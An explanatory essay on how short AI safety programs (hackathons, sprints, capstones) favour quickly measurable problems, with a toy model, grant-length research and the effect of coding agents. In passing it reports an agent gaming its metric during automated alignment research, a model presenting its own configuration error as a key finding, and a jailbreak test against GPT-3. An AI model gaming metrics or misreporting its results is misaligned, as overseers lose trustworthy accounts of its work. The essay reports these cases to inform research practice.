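# Hackathons, research sprints and capstone projects in AI safety, and the problems they favor

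## What the short programs are and what is asked of them

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A large part of it is alignment, which is about getting those systems to do what people intend. Many people do their first AI safety research in a weekend, or in a few weeks of evenings after a course. In a research sprint, or research hackathon, teams have about two or three days to choose a question, work on it and submit a short report. A capstone project comes at the end of a course or after it, takes several weeks and produces a piece of writing or code.

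Both formats require newcomers to produce something by a fixed date. The worry is that they favor questions a small team can answer by measuring something over questions that need long thought. Whether they do, and whether the deadline is the cause, depends a good deal on how the programs run.

### Three lengths of project

Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs weekend sprints throughout the year that anyone can enter. It has had more than 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects, according to its *About* page. The sign-up form for its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), a November event, has a box for people with no AI safety experience and another for people who have published in the field.

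In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) describe a submission as a "research MVP" (from the software term "minimum viable product"), meaning a short write-up with any code and data. On the form for Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), which starts on December 11, teams submit a PDF report and an abstract covering "what you did, what you found". That wording suits experiments better than arguments, though the form doesn't rule them out. Judges score the reports, a few teams win prizes, and the best may go on to Apart's longer fellowship. Some sprints last more than a weekend, such as the AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*, which takes six days in December 2026.

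Capstones mostly draw people who have just finished a course. *How to do an excellent AI alignment project* (Jones, 2024) introduced the four-week project that ended one such course. Participants brought an initial idea and improved it with help from their discussion group. Jones hoped the result would be both a portfolio piece and a real contribution to the field. The present-day equivalent is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants work for 25 hours and publish a write-up, and those with the top projects give short talks at BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*. The spring 2026 round spread the 25 hours over five weeks, according to an event listing from the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint May 2026*.

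A weekend sprint also allows about 25 hours of work. For a sprint in Berkeley at the end of January 2026, Apart Research scheduled five hours on Friday evening and ten on each of the next two days. A capstone may therefore involve no more work than a sprint, but the work is spread over more days. This leaves time for an expert to review the plan, for the team to repeat a failed run, and for someone to notice that the question made no sense.

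For comparison, some longer programs run part-time projects over about three months. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130 projects in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The round ran from mid-February to mid-May at 5 to 20 hours a week, or very roughly 65 to 260 hours in all. Applicants needed no research experience, although some projects called for particular skills. Participants show their work at a closing event. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) announced more than 90 projects from the previous round, and papers from earlier rounds had reached major machine learning conferences. *AI Safety Camp 11* announced a similar program for January to April 2026 and invited people to join teams on projects that the organizers had already selected.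 One of those teams set out to map the unstated assumptions behind predictions of human extinction from AI, and expected to produce an essay or a series of essays.

In both three-month programs, someone else has usually framed the question before the newcomer arrives. The programs therefore differ from a sprint in more than length, which complicates any comparison.

### From 15 participants to hundreds of entries

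The capstone was the first of these formats. In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran an online course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Its 168 participants met in small groups for seven weeks to discuss readings. Afterwards they could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a capstone project of their choice.

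Apart Research began its hackathons the following year under the name Alignment Jams. *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), the announcement of the first, presented it as a test of whether hackathons could produce real results and ideas, give participants research experience, and scale up as a way into the field. In *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022), Apart's Esben Kran reported 15 participants and seven projects after 44 hours of work. More events soon followed, on interpretability in November and on testing AI systems in December, according to posts under the *Apart Research* tag on the web forum LessWrong.

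The events had grown considerably by November 2025, when JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding*, counted more than 5,000 participants over 45 hackathons and described one under way that weekend with over 1,000 participants and 15 local groups. Schipper (2026), writing from the judges' side in *Eight reports, one bar*, reports that the September 2026 sprint on AI incidents drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Sign-ups far outnumber entries, partly because people work in teams and partly because many never finish or never turn up.

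### One weekend in June 2026

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran over the weekend of June 19–21, 2026, with 17 physical hubs across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of 4 to 8 pages. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the weekend was like. Gelves is a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon before he ran the hub.

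Some of the selection happened before work began. The Bogotá hub received 179 applications for about 40 places. Gelves asked each applicant which problem they would work on and how they would start, adding that he wanted to see whether they could picture something "concrete and feasible to tackle over a weekend". He accepted about 60 people, expecting some to drop out, and 33 came.

Participants spent most of Friday listening to talks and finding teammates. The Da Nang hub's page, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, lists a dinner at six and an online kick-off at seven. Teams also had to pick one of the four tracks into which the organizers grouped entries: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and AI governance. In Mexico, where AI Safety México ran two of the hubs, the first day included a three-hour rehearsal. The rehearsal revealed that many participants expected to build and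 ship a product, and mentors spent time steering them toward a research question.

Saturday was for research. Teams at the Bengaluru hub had to scope a specific problem and then build "a tool, evaluation, policy analysis, or research contribution", according to the hub's page, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. In Bogotá, mentors were available, and talks were scheduled around lunch to avoid breaking up the day. The internet connection was poor and the hub had no computing credits to give out, so participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own processor time.

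In Bogotá, 24 people were still at work on Sunday, despite a national election that day. About 15 presented their projects at eight in the evening, and 12 stayed until five the next morning to finish writing. Of the original 33 participants, 25 submitted a total of 11 reports. Most had never done AI safety research before.

The whole event produced 216 submissions. Going by Gelves's table of hubs, about 130 came from the hub cities, and the rest presumably from people working remotely. Judges named six winners and seven honorable mentions.

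### Four kinds of work

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a standardized evaluation. At the 2022 hackathon, Sabrina Zaki, Luke Ring and Aleks Baskakovs put false statements such as "Eggs are vegan" to a language model in a chatty tone. In some runs they told the model to be truthful, and in others to be truthful and also friendly or agreeable. Kran reported that the model corrected falsehoods less reliably when it was also told to be agreeable. The experiment consisted of a few prompts and a tally of the answers.

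Jailbreak studies measure how often, and on what kinds of request, a model's refusal training fails. Another team at the same event ran a similar test. They wrote 123 harmful requests to GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, and rated 115 of the responses dangerous. OpenAI's website had flagged only 22. This tested the site's warnings more than the model's refusals. Small changes in wording seemed to determine whether a warning appeared, but the team had not varied the wording systematically and could not say much about why.

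An interpretability experiment examines a model's activations or other internal computations to explain what the model does. In *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022), Alex Foote started with passages of text that strongly activate a single neuron, one small unit of the network. His method pruned the passages and generated variations of them to make it easier to work out what the neuron responds to.

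Conceptual work clarifies a problem, an argument or a definition, and it mainly produces reasoning or proof. A well-known example is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, posed in 2021 with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the vault while the owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the owners still see a diamond on their screen. Because the system is good at predicting what will happen in the vault, its internal computations may well contain the fact that the diamond is gone. The problem is how the owners could get the system to report that fact.

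They might train it to answer questions. They would ask whether the diamond is there, in many situations where they are sure of the answer, and reward correct replies. The trouble is that two quite different rules earn full marks in this training:

- report what is in the vault, as far as the system can tell;
- report what a person watching the camera would believe.

The two rules give the same answer in every case the owners can check, so more training data of the same kind will not distinguish them. They give different answers when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when the owners need the truth. The practical motive, according to EleutherAI's *Alignment* page, is that people will not always be able to check the claims of smarter models. Someone working on the general problem might propose a training method, look for a scenario in which it still produces the wrong rule, and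 start again, and after a month they may have no results to plot.

A weekend team can still work on part of this problem. At a hackathon that Apart Research ran in December 2022, with 34 participants and 11 projects, one winning team tested a method for reading latent knowledge out of a model. They found that it generalized, and they started building a benchmark using examples from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. They were working on a quickly testable subproblem, meaning a part of a larger safety problem on which a small team can get an observable result within hours or days. By the deadline they had a result that they could write up and a judge could assess, though it did not show how to deal with the photograph in front of the lens.

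### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry about short programs runs together three claims, and it is quite possible to accept one of them and reject the others.

One claim is that short programs mostly produce work that can be tested quickly. Checking this requires counting everything participants submit. Prizewinners are the easiest projects to find, but they are a poor sample of the rest. In June 2026 the judges recognized 13 of 216 entries, or 6 percent. The count also requires a rule for classifying mixed projects. One winning project from Bogotá, for example, combined a dataset of drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia with an analysis of how to govern the technology.

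A further claim is that the deadline causes this. Finding many benchmarks among the projects at the end of a weekend does not establish that, because the organizers have usually shaped the choice of problem by then. In the comments under *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, one reason given for the choice of topic is that this kind of research "gives qualitative results very quickly". Gelves asked for weekend-sized ideas on the application form. The deadline could still be the cause indirectly, if organizers do these things because of it. In that case, a different brief should change the projects even when the deadline stays the same, which can be checked. The other useful comparison would give similar people a similar brief and more time. The three-month programs come closest to that, though imperfectly. In the spring 2026 round that Covarrubias and Topaz announced, seven of the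 130-odd projects came under philosophy of AI and 18 under mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. This is only a hint, because conceptual projects may also sit under other headings, but it suggests that a shortage of time is not the whole explanation.

A count of reports cannot support the claim that these first projects shape newcomers' idea of the field. Testing it would require asking participants, before a program and again some months afterwards, which problems they think belong to alignment, and asking similar people who did not take part the same questions. Organizers have mostly asked about other things, such as whether people want to join the field. Kran reported an average rise of 12.5 percent in the probability that participants would work in alignment, and 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey in Bogotá were trying to move into AI safety.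 People could want to join the field with almost any idea of which problems belong to it.

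## How a deadline narrows the choice of problem

A deadline can lead a team to avoid hard questions even if nobody intends it. A team that wants to hand something in on Sunday night will consider how long each idea takes to set up, how many tries it will get, and how likely each try is to work. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be, and how much of it comes from things organizers could change while keeping the same deadline.

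### A toy model

Suppose a team has T hours. Before it can try anything, it must spend c hours on setup, which might mean reading, getting code to run or working out what the question even is. Each attempt then takes r hours and has a chance p of giving a reportable result, meaning something the team can write up and a judge can assess by the deadline. The number of attempts that fit is

n = (T − c) / r, rounded down.

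A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of having at least one reportable result by the deadline is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Two hypothetical projects, with invented numbers, illustrate how the formula behaves. The first, an evaluation, takes 10 hours to set up and 5 hours per attempt, and each attempt has a 40 percent chance of working. The second, a conceptual question, takes 30 hours to set up and 10 hours per attempt, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working.

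With 40 hours, the team doing the evaluation gets six attempts, and its chance of a result is 1 − 0.6^6, or 95 percent. The team with the conceptual question spends most of its time on setup, so it gets one attempt and has a 5 percent chance. With 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, the evaluation is practically certain to succeed. The team with the conceptual question gets 37 attempts, and its chance rises to 1 − 0.95^37, or 85 percent.

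| Hours available | Attempts at the evaluation | Chance of a result | Attempts at the conceptual question | Chance of a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 3 | 78% | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 6 | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| 60 | 10 | 99% | 3 | 14% |
| 400 | 78 | about 100% | 37 | 85% |

Suppose also that the team thinks a conceptual result would be worth ten times as much as an evaluation, and that it compares projects by multiplying value by chance of success. At 40 hours, the evaluation scores 0.95 and the conceptual question 0.5, so the team picks the evaluation. At 400 hours, the scores are 1 and 8.5, so it picks the conceptual question, even though its opinion of what matters hasn't changed. For the team to prefer the conceptual question, the result would have to be worth about 19 times as much as the evaluation at 40 hours, but only about 1.2 times as much at 400 hours.

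With these inputs, the conceptual question becomes the better choice at 60 hours, which is surprisingly early. Participants in SPAR, the three-month mentoring program, put in at least roughly 65 hours, so they should already prefer it. A real weekend sprint allows closer to 25 hours than 40, which is too little time for a team to finish the setup for the conceptual question.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

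The result at 40 hours is sensitive to the assumptions. If each conceptual attempt had a 10 percent chance instead of 5, the conceptual question would be worth 1.0 and narrowly beat the evaluation. It would also win if its setup took 20 hours instead of 30, because the team would then get two attempts. If three teammates each did the reading and made a separate attempt, they would have a 14 percent chance between them, which is worth 1.4. Under any of these assumptions, more time still favors the conceptual question, because both projects' chances approach certainty and the easier one loses its advantage.

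Setup is also the easiest input for organizers to change. A participant who has just finished seven weeks of readings has already done some of the 30 hours. A brief that explained a conceptual problem well, including the approaches that have failed, could save a team more of those hours, as starter code does for an experiment.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but research attempts rarely are. A team with 37 attempts can learn from its failures, which would make later attempts more likely to work, but a team with one attempt cannot. Some questions are also beyond the people working on them. Suppose that half of all conceptual questions are hopeless for the team, and that the other half offer a 10 percent chance per attempt. The chance of success at 40 hours is still 5 percent, but the chance at 400 hours drops from 85 percent to 49. The conceptual question is still the better choice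 if its result is worth ten times as much. But about half the teams that choose it will have nothing after ten weeks, and for most of that time they could not have known whether their question was hopeless.

The 5 percent may be a fair guess at the chance of settling a conceptual question, but a more serious problem is that a team can report an argument without settling one. In the diamond problem, for instance, one proposed training method and a scenario that defeats it would be a small contribution that a judge could assess on Monday. If the chance of getting that far in one attempt were 50 percent, and the result were worth twice as much as an evaluation, the two projects would have about the same expected value at 40 hours.

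The same leniency already applies to evaluations, since a table of scores can be reported whether or not the test measures what its makers think it does. Some of the advantage of evaluations therefore comes from what people agree to call a result and has little to do with the deadline.

The example also assumes that the team multiplies each project's value by its chance of producing a result. Many newcomers just want to finish with a piece of work they can show to a mentor or an employer. A team like that should consider only the chance of having a result, so it would choose the evaluation whether it had 40 hours (a 95 percent chance, against 5 percent for the other project) or 400 hours (100 percent against 85).

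### Longer grants in the life sciences

Economists have studied a version of this question among professional scientists, for whom the deadline is the end of a grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, chooses scientists and gives them great freedom over what to work on. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government funder, mostly pays for specific projects with deliverables the scientist sets out beforehand.

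The economists followed 73 scientists who won HHMI support between 1993 and 1995 and tracked their work through 2006, according to MIT News. The main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Because the groups differed from the start, Azoulay and his coauthors gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group. They then compared how each group's output changed over time, rather than the totals.

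HHMI support raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39 percent, and output of papers in the top percentile for citations by 96 percent, according to figures quoted in a critical review on the blog Nintil. The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the award. Judging by the keywords on their papers, they took up new topics more often. An increase in both highly cited and little-cited papers is what one would expect from people who have started to take bigger risks.

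The official lengths of the HHMI and NIH grants hardly differed, so comparing them gives little evidence that scientists attempt harder things when they have more time. MIT News reports that HHMI support came in five-year terms and that the NIH grants ran for three to five years.

The larger difference was what happened at the end of a term. Nintil puts the HHMI renewal rate above 80 percent, and the typical investigator ended up with about 16 years of support. The chance of renewing an NIH grant started at around 30 percent. Scientists who lost HHMI support got two more years of money to wind down, whereas NIH money stopped at once. HHMI investigators also believed their first review was lenient and that reviewers cared more about whether they had started uncertain new projects than about what they had achieved. So the HHMI scientists could plan further ahead mainly because their funder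 forgave failure. A study of this kind can't separate the effect of the extra years from the effects of that forgiveness and the freedom to change topic.

Selection is a further difficulty, because HHMI was looking for people who had already had a major success. By Nintil's calculation, its scientists had on average 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent for citations as the comparison group before the award. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, so most of the raw gap was there from the start. The weighting corrects for differences that appear in a publication record. But HHMI also interviewed its candidates, and its interviewers may well have noticed promise that the record did not show. The gap was also smaller against a stronger comparison group, 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. MIT News reports that the HHMI group published about as many papers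 in the top 5 percent as this group, though still 50 percent more in the top 1 percent.

### Asking professors about imaginary grants

An experiment can separate length from everything else by assigning it at random. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, did this with grants that did not exist. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American research institutions and asked each of them to imagine suddenly receiving a grant. The survey software picked the size of the grant at random, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two years to ten. The professors could spend the money on any research they liked. They then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make, from a list of five:

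- pursue riskier projects;
- increase speed;
- pursue projects less related to their current work;
- increase the size of ongoing projects;
- increase accuracy or reliability.

Longer grants made professors less likely to choose speed, and made those with tenure, but not others, more likely to choose riskier projects. Both effects were small, with a realistic change of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's design moving the chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would have given up only about $50,000 of the grant for an extra year.

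These are answers to a hypothetical question, and only about 3 percent of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. The respondents looked much like the other professors on the measures the economists could check, and the random assignment means that selection cannot explain the differences between long and short grants. The survey is better evidence than the HHMI comparison on the narrow question of whether length alone changes what scientists say they would do, and it points to a weak effect.

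### From years to a weekend

Both studies cover periods much longer than a weekend. The shortest grant in the survey lasted two years, long enough to set up almost any project and fail at it several times. In the toy model, extra time matters most when a team can barely finish one attempt. Going from 40 hours to 52, an increase of 30 percent, nearly doubles the chance of a conceptual result, from 5 percent to just under 10. The same proportional increase from 400 hours to 520 raises the chance from 85 percent to 92. A small effect among professors is therefore compatible with a large one among participants in a weekend hackathon.

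The finding about tenure probably applies better to newcomers. Most of them are in a weaker position than an untenured professor, since they are still trying to get into the field and may need the project as evidence that they can do research. If people need security to use extra time for riskier work, a longer program may only give newcomers more time to polish a safe project.

One can also argue that a sprint is an unusually low-risk place to try something that will probably not work. A failed grant can damage a career, while a failed hackathon project takes up a weekend, and most participants have a job or degree course to return to. Failure does seem to do little harm, but participants may not see it that way, particularly when there are prizes and a fellowship for the teams that succeed.

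In advice to other organizers about event length, Esben Kran of Apart Research says that the few one-day events Apart ran never worked very well, except for brainstorming. This fits the toy model, in which ten hours are not enough for a single attempt at the evaluation. But it complicates the idea that less time always means more experiments, because a short enough event leaves time only to discuss ideas.

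Kran also warns against going beyond a weekend. In his experience, people given three weeks spend much less time on their projects than people given a weekend. Some don't take part because they expect to lose to competitors who can work through the week. Kran calls the effect counterintuitive but predictable, and says prizes could change it. He gives no counts, and Apart has built its program around weekends, so this is only an experienced organizer's impression. If it is right, moving the deadline back can reduce T, because T in the formula is hours of work, not days on the calendar. A program that wanted to make room for questions that take longer would also have to get participants to commit the hours, as BlueDot's project sprint tries to do by asking for a set number.

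He also says that teams often have no working code and no settled idea on Sunday morning, yet still submit a project that wins the top prize. They have usually spent Saturday trying ideas and dropping them. If that is common, a winning project can go from idea to report in less than a day, so real sprint experiments must take less time than the evaluation in the example. Short projects also have an advantage that the formula leaves out. A team whose first idea fails late on Saturday can still start a small experiment, but it has no time for a question that needs 30 hours of reading.

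### What coding agents change

All of these inputs are for work done by people. By late 2026 a participant can hand much of the programming to an AI coding agent, which writes and runs code by itself, so the setup and the attempts should take less time.

Suppose agents cut the evaluation's setup from 10 hours to 2, and each attempt from 5 hours to 1. In 40 hours, the team can then make 38 attempts instead of six, but its chance of a result rises only from 95 percent to nearly 100. If agents don't help with the conceptual question, the evaluation becomes slightly more attractive. The team can use the hours it saves to test more models or prompts.

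Agents make a bigger difference to experiments that used to be slightly too large. For example, fine-tuning a small model and checking how its behavior changes might take 30 hours of setup and 15 hours per attempt, with a 30 percent chance of success each time. A single attempt would take 45 hours in total, so a team with 40 hours couldn't finish one. If agents reduce the setup to 10 hours and each attempt to 5, the team has time for six attempts and an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. This widens the range of feasible problems, but only among experiments.

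The case for the conceptual question depends largely on whether agents also save time on reading and reasoning. If they cut its setup from 30 hours to 10, the team gets three attempts and a 14 percent chance of success, and it should switch to that question, given a result worth ten times as much. Such a saving is plausible, because language models are good at explaining a literature to newcomers. But each attempt also includes checking whether an argument holds, and producing arguments faster does not shorten that check.

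Evidence on how much time agents save comes mostly from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates what agents do for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, about the length of one attempt at the evaluation in the example, the figure rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Success also depended heavily on the type of task, with agents completing 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of writing code to run and serve models.

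Agents do seem to lead to more experiments. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, citing an earlier OpenAI publication, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

Checking takes up some of the time that agents save. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update old scientific programs. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results. Arcadia Impact's alignment team had a similar experience when reading the logs of its own automated research. In one case described in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the researcher in charge knew the task well but still missed that an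 agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. A newcomer near the end of a weekend hackathon is less likely to notice this.

### Forty-eight hours of automated research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the nearest thing to a hackathon for AI agents. They gave the agents up to 48 hours, the length of the June 2026 hackathon, to reduce one undesirable behavior in a small language model. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten behaviors, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score on several safety benchmarks. Then it would try again, with access to the other agents' findings.

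The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, since the researchers got one attempt, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150.

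This is the toy model with a very large n, and its arithmetic worked only because someone had supplied a score. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast the failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They also found that the variety of the agents' ideas stayed flat or fell slightly as the scores rose. But *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the paper, describes two further runs that accepted a method only if another AI model judged it sufficiently new. The winning methods in those runs became more novel than the human ones, though people had still chosen the problems.

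People can sometimes turn a harder problem into one with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for the long-horizon problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers that a method closed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents outperformed human researchers and closed 97 percent of the gap on one dataset, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

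This is the best argument that agents widen the range of problems. A weekend team with agents could take on a measurable piece of a deep question that would once have needed a laboratory. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that automated experiments could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI systems' output, including output that people find hard to judge. But getting from the deep question to a measurable piece is itself conceptual work, and in Wen and colleagues' study the researchers had done it before the agents started.

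Agents are weaker at deciding what is worth doing and what a result means. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard for employees.

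One of the failures could easily happen at a hackathon. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on answers too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Under the toy model this is a success, because a team could write it up and a judge with many entries to read might well accept it. Agents may therefore raise the chance of a reportable result more than the chance of a true one.

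This evidence suggests that agents mostly let teams run larger experiments, including some that were previously infeasible, and help less with questions that nobody has yet made measurable. Larger experiments can still be better. With an agent, the 2022 team that tested the warnings on GPT-3 could have tried thousands of rewordings in an afternoon and found out what triggered the warnings.

Who benefits from agents will depend on who can pay for them. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study were far cheaper, at about $4 an hour each, but running five of them for 48 hours would still cost about $960, not counting graphics processors. A question that needs only reading and argument costs almost nothing to attempt, which is an advantage the formula leaves out for teams that have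 to pay for their own processor time, as those in Bogotá did.

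## How briefs, starter code and judging steer projects

In the toy model, a team can pick any problem. Before a real event begins, organizers choose the theme, divide it into tracks, prepare code and decide how judges will score the reports. Any of these choices could tilt projects toward experiments, and most would have the same effect even if teams had a year.

### Four tracks on manipulation

Apart Research's hackathon on AI manipulation, held on January 9–11, 2026, is a good example because its brief was so detailed. More than 500 people took part and submitted 70 projects, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. The page for the Montréal site, *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, lists four tracks:

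- Measurement and evaluation asks for benchmarks of sycophancy and persuasion, ways to detect deception, and checks on whether laboratory tests resemble real use.
- Real-world analysis asks for studies of chat logs, social media and customer service transcripts, and for systems that watch for manipulation in deployed products.
- Mitigations asks for prototype countermeasures, tools that help users resist manipulation, and governance proposals based on data.
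- The open track takes studies of groups of AI agents, analysis of how manipulation research could itself be misused, theory, and anything else empirical.

Each of the four tracks has four suggestions. Only one of the 16 is explicitly for conceptual work: "Develop novel theoretical frameworks for understanding AI manipulation." The next suggestion is for "other empirical projects", which seems to count the theoretical one as empirical too.

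On a generous reading, three more suggestions leave room for an argument. A team could reason about what it would take to attribute manipulative intent to a model, whether existing tests measure the right thing, or misuse of the research. But the rest of the brief emphasizes practical work. It separately lists six things to build, none of them theoretical, and describes a suitable researcher as one ready to test ideas "through practical implementation". The brief can therefore affect who signs up as well as what they do, because someone with a good idea about the difference between manipulation and persuasion might well decide that the event was for other people.

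The brief's definitions also settle some questions that a conceptual team might have wanted to ask. They count persuasion as manipulative when it bypasses rational decision-making. They also count reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in how it is scored, as manipulation, although a program can do that without influencing anybody. A team building a benchmark can accept these definitions and start work, but if a team doubts them and wants to make that its project, the only obvious place for it is the open track.

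The organizers justified this emphasis by arguing that safety work depends on honest evaluation, that current tools for detecting manipulation are inadequate, and that most existing evaluations are toy benchmarks that miss what happens in real use. These reasons would apply equally to a year-long project. They fit a weekend event a little awkwardly, since a benchmark that a team builds in a weekend is quite likely to be another toy.

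### Who sets the topic

In 2023, Apart Research applied for money to run five more hackathons. Its application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, proposed evaluations, research entrepreneurship, safety benchmarking, interpretability and AI safety standards as topics, and described them as important, relevant to future research and "approachable". The deadline may be one reason to choose approachable topics, because a weekend is too short for a topic that takes a month to understand. But such a topic would also put off beginners with plenty of time.

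One choice of topic can reach many people. By then Apart had run 13 hackathons with more than 69 local events, about five per hackathon. Renan Araujo, who hosted one in Brazil, wrote in support of the application that finding good questions and speakers would have been too much work for his own organization, and that Apart had solved this problem. Local hosts who take part for that reason will mostly use the questions they are given.

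Outside organizations sometimes set the topic. Apart Research lets partners commission hackathons on subjects they care about, and says one such event tested the tools of Goodfire, an interpretability company. The most tightly specified example is a March 2024 hackathon for METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR needed tasks to give AI agents, such as setting up a program that watches a seller's website and reports when computer chips come into stock.

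Participants could contribute at three stages, each with its own payment:

| Contribution | Estimated work | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| An idea for a task | not stated | $20 |
| A written specification | 2 to 6 hours | $200 |
| A working implementation | 6 to 12 hours, plus testing | up to $4,500 for a task that takes a professional 10 hours |

Two of the three contributions involved no programming, so people who didn't code could take part. But participants earned roughly $33 to $100 an hour for a specification and could earn several times that for an implementation, even after allowing for testing. All three contributions led to the same kind of product, a task, and Safe AI Lausanne's local brief said tasks needed automatic scoring from 0 to 1. That requirement rules out any question whose answer is an argument. Participants could also take an idea from METR's existing list instead of choosing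 their own question.

Apart says that its work for METR produced hundreds of tasks, though that figure may include bare ideas as well as finished code. They were all material for evaluations because that was what METR was paying for. A longer deadline would probably have produced better tasks, but not a different kind of work such as essays. METR had already asked the public for ideas, specifications and implementations outside the hackathon. It wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20 hours.

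Sponsors had a gentler influence on the AI and biosecurity hackathon of April 2026. Each of its four tracks had a sponsor that also supplied mentors and judges, so an organization interested in, say, screening orders for synthetic DNA could help shape the question, advise the teams and score the results. The organizers also rejected some proposed tracks as too dangerous because they would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures.

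Before the June 2026 hackathon, AI Safety México mapped existing work in the country and found that most of it was in AI security and AI governance. The team then met organizers of other Latin American hubs, and together they agreed on the four tracks that the hubs shared. Basing tracks on existing work is a sensible way to find mentors and judges, and six mentors and 12 judges took part. It also tends to reproduce whatever a region already has. If nobody in a country works on the theory of alignment, the mapping will not include it, and the next group of newcomers will be less likely to meet someone who works on it. But the same method can also favor work without experiments, as it did here with governance.

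### Two commands and a result

Starter code is working code or a notebook that organizers give participants so that a small change produces an original experiment. Kran advises other organizers that participants should ideally be able to produce something worth submitting by copying a code repository from the internet and typing two commands, or by working through a notebook in a web browser. He says people almost never hand in the template itself, because they use its pieces to build something stronger.

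For its early interpretability hackathons, Apart prepared videos and notebooks, some with the researcher Neel Nanda. Other people wrote similar introductions. LessWrong's list of posts under Apart's name includes a January 2023 guide to doing interpretability on a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in 50 lines of code or less.

Suppose an organizer writes a notebook that measures sycophancy. It loads a model, asks it 200 factual questions, tells it each time that the user favors a wrong answer, and counts how often the model gives that answer. One command installs the software and another runs the test. A team could translate the questions into Spanish, have the user claim to be a doctor, or try a different model. Even a small change like these can produce a new fact, because nobody knows the result beforehand.

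For a question such as whether flattery is manipulative when the user has asked for it, an organizer could hand out a good existing argument and a team could change one premise. The team would have a new text in a minute or two, but no one would know whether it was any good until somebody had checked every step that relied on the old premise. The notebook spares the team some of this checking because it includes a way to measure the result.

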